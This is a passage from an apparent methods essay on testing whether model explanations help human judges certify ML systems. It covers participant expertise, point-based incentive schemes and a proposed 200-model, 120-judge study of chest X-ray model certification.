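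Testing one model is enough to support some conclusions. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment shows that people can approve a model that uses race when its summary leaves race out, and testing more models could not overturn that. A randomised comparison of two displays for the same model is also sound evidence about which display worked better for that model. But a certifier cannot use either result to estimate how often such omissions will lead people to approve a model.

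Researchers can test more models without recruiting more participants. They could divide the same 200 participants among 50 defective models and 50 sound ones. Each model would have few judges, but the average would cover a range of defects. Cardozo and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks, so producing enough models of that size is feasible.

### Judges who are not certifiers

Most of the people in the table had little training in the task and faced no consequences for getting it wrong. Adebayo and colleagues report that even in the 2022 dog study, only 30 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers and 21 as practitioners, while 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. A professional would know the product, spend longer on it, and probably have colleagues to consult. Stumpf and colleagues think online participants could stand in for job applicants,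 but that specialists such as hiring managers are harder to imitate.

Short training is a related weakness. Chu and colleagues accept that extensive training might have changed their results, but add that in earlier work on another task, teaching people to read such maps didn't improve their performance when they could also see the model's predictions.

The strongest reply is that expertise has not reliably helped judges. People who knew formal methods were much more confident about the robot's rules but only somewhat more accurate. Someone testing a model that identifies dog breeds also needs no professional knowledge to see that a canyon is irrelevant. This reply is weaker for medical images, where the judge has to know which parts of a lung or a hand should matter. Doctors reacted to poor saliency maps on chest X-rays, while online workers guessing ages did not, so results from one group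 should not be assumed to apply to the other. Researchers could settle the question for a given task by having professionals and lay people judge the same models.

Researchers can make the stakes of a certification task more realistic without putting patients at risk. Stumpf and colleagues describe investment games in which participants bet points on an AI system. For certification, each judge could start with a balance, gain one point for approving a sound model, lose nine for approving a defective one, and gain or lose nothing by refusing. Approving a model then gains points on average only when the chance of a defect is below 10 per cent. Judges who want to keep their points therefore have to be about as cautious as a hospital for which a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, although losing points is still a weaker deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit.

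### A study that could support a strong claim

Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help certifiers keep unreliable X-ray models out of hospitals. They could collect 200 models from many developers, all trained on records from before a certain date, and run each one on later patients from other hospitals. Half the models would meet a performance standard the researchers had set in advance, and half would fail it. Most of the failures should have natural causes, but a minority could come from planted faults of several strengths.

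The judges would be 120 people who assess medical products for a living. They would know what the model is for and which patients it will serve, but not what faults to expect or how many of the models failed. The researchers would assign them at random to three groups of 40:

- **Standard evidence.** These judges see the documentation, the ordinary test scores and a sample of predictions.
- **Explanations.** These judges see the same material with explanations.
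- **Extra testing.** These judges see the standard material and can run the model on cases of their own choice.

Everyone would have half an hour per model. The third group is essential because explanations take time to read, and a hospital needs to know whether that time would be better spent on more tests. If explanations lead to better decisions than the standard evidence but worse ones than extra testing, they help, but the hospital would do better to run more tests. Davis and colleagues would also compare the judges with the machine's own performance. Here that could be a fixed rule that approves any model above a certain test score. If the rule makes fewer errors than the judges, the case for human certifiers is weak, whatever evidence they see.

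If each judge assessed 15 models, every model would receive three verdicts in each group, for a total of 1,800 verdicts. Each judge would need seven and a half hours. If the judges refused 70 per cent of the 100 defective models, the 95 per cent margin of error from the choice of models would be at most about 9 percentage points. Comparisons between groups would be more precise because all three groups would judge the same 200 models.

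That overlap also guards against a mistake that Vohra and Ravikiran caught in their own work. In one part of their study, new instructions seemed to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points relative to other applicants. But the two groups of names had appeared on different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications. They also found that candidates gained 0.11 positions in a ranking by being first on the list, so each judge should see the models in a random order. Like Vohra and Ravikiran, the researchers running the certification task should choose their main comparison before they collect data. The average loss per verdict would be a sensible choice, with misses and false alarms weighted as in the points scheme.

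The criterion for judging certifiers' verdicts has to be the model's later performance, because an approval is a prediction about how the model will do in use. Later performance also reflects faults that nobody thought to plant. But it is easy to observe only for models that someone has approved. Stumpf and colleagues describe the same problem with loans, where a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Archived records avoid this problem, since the researchers can run all 200 models on the later patients regardless of the verdicts. A hospital would still have to run a trial to learn how doctors respond to a model's advice.
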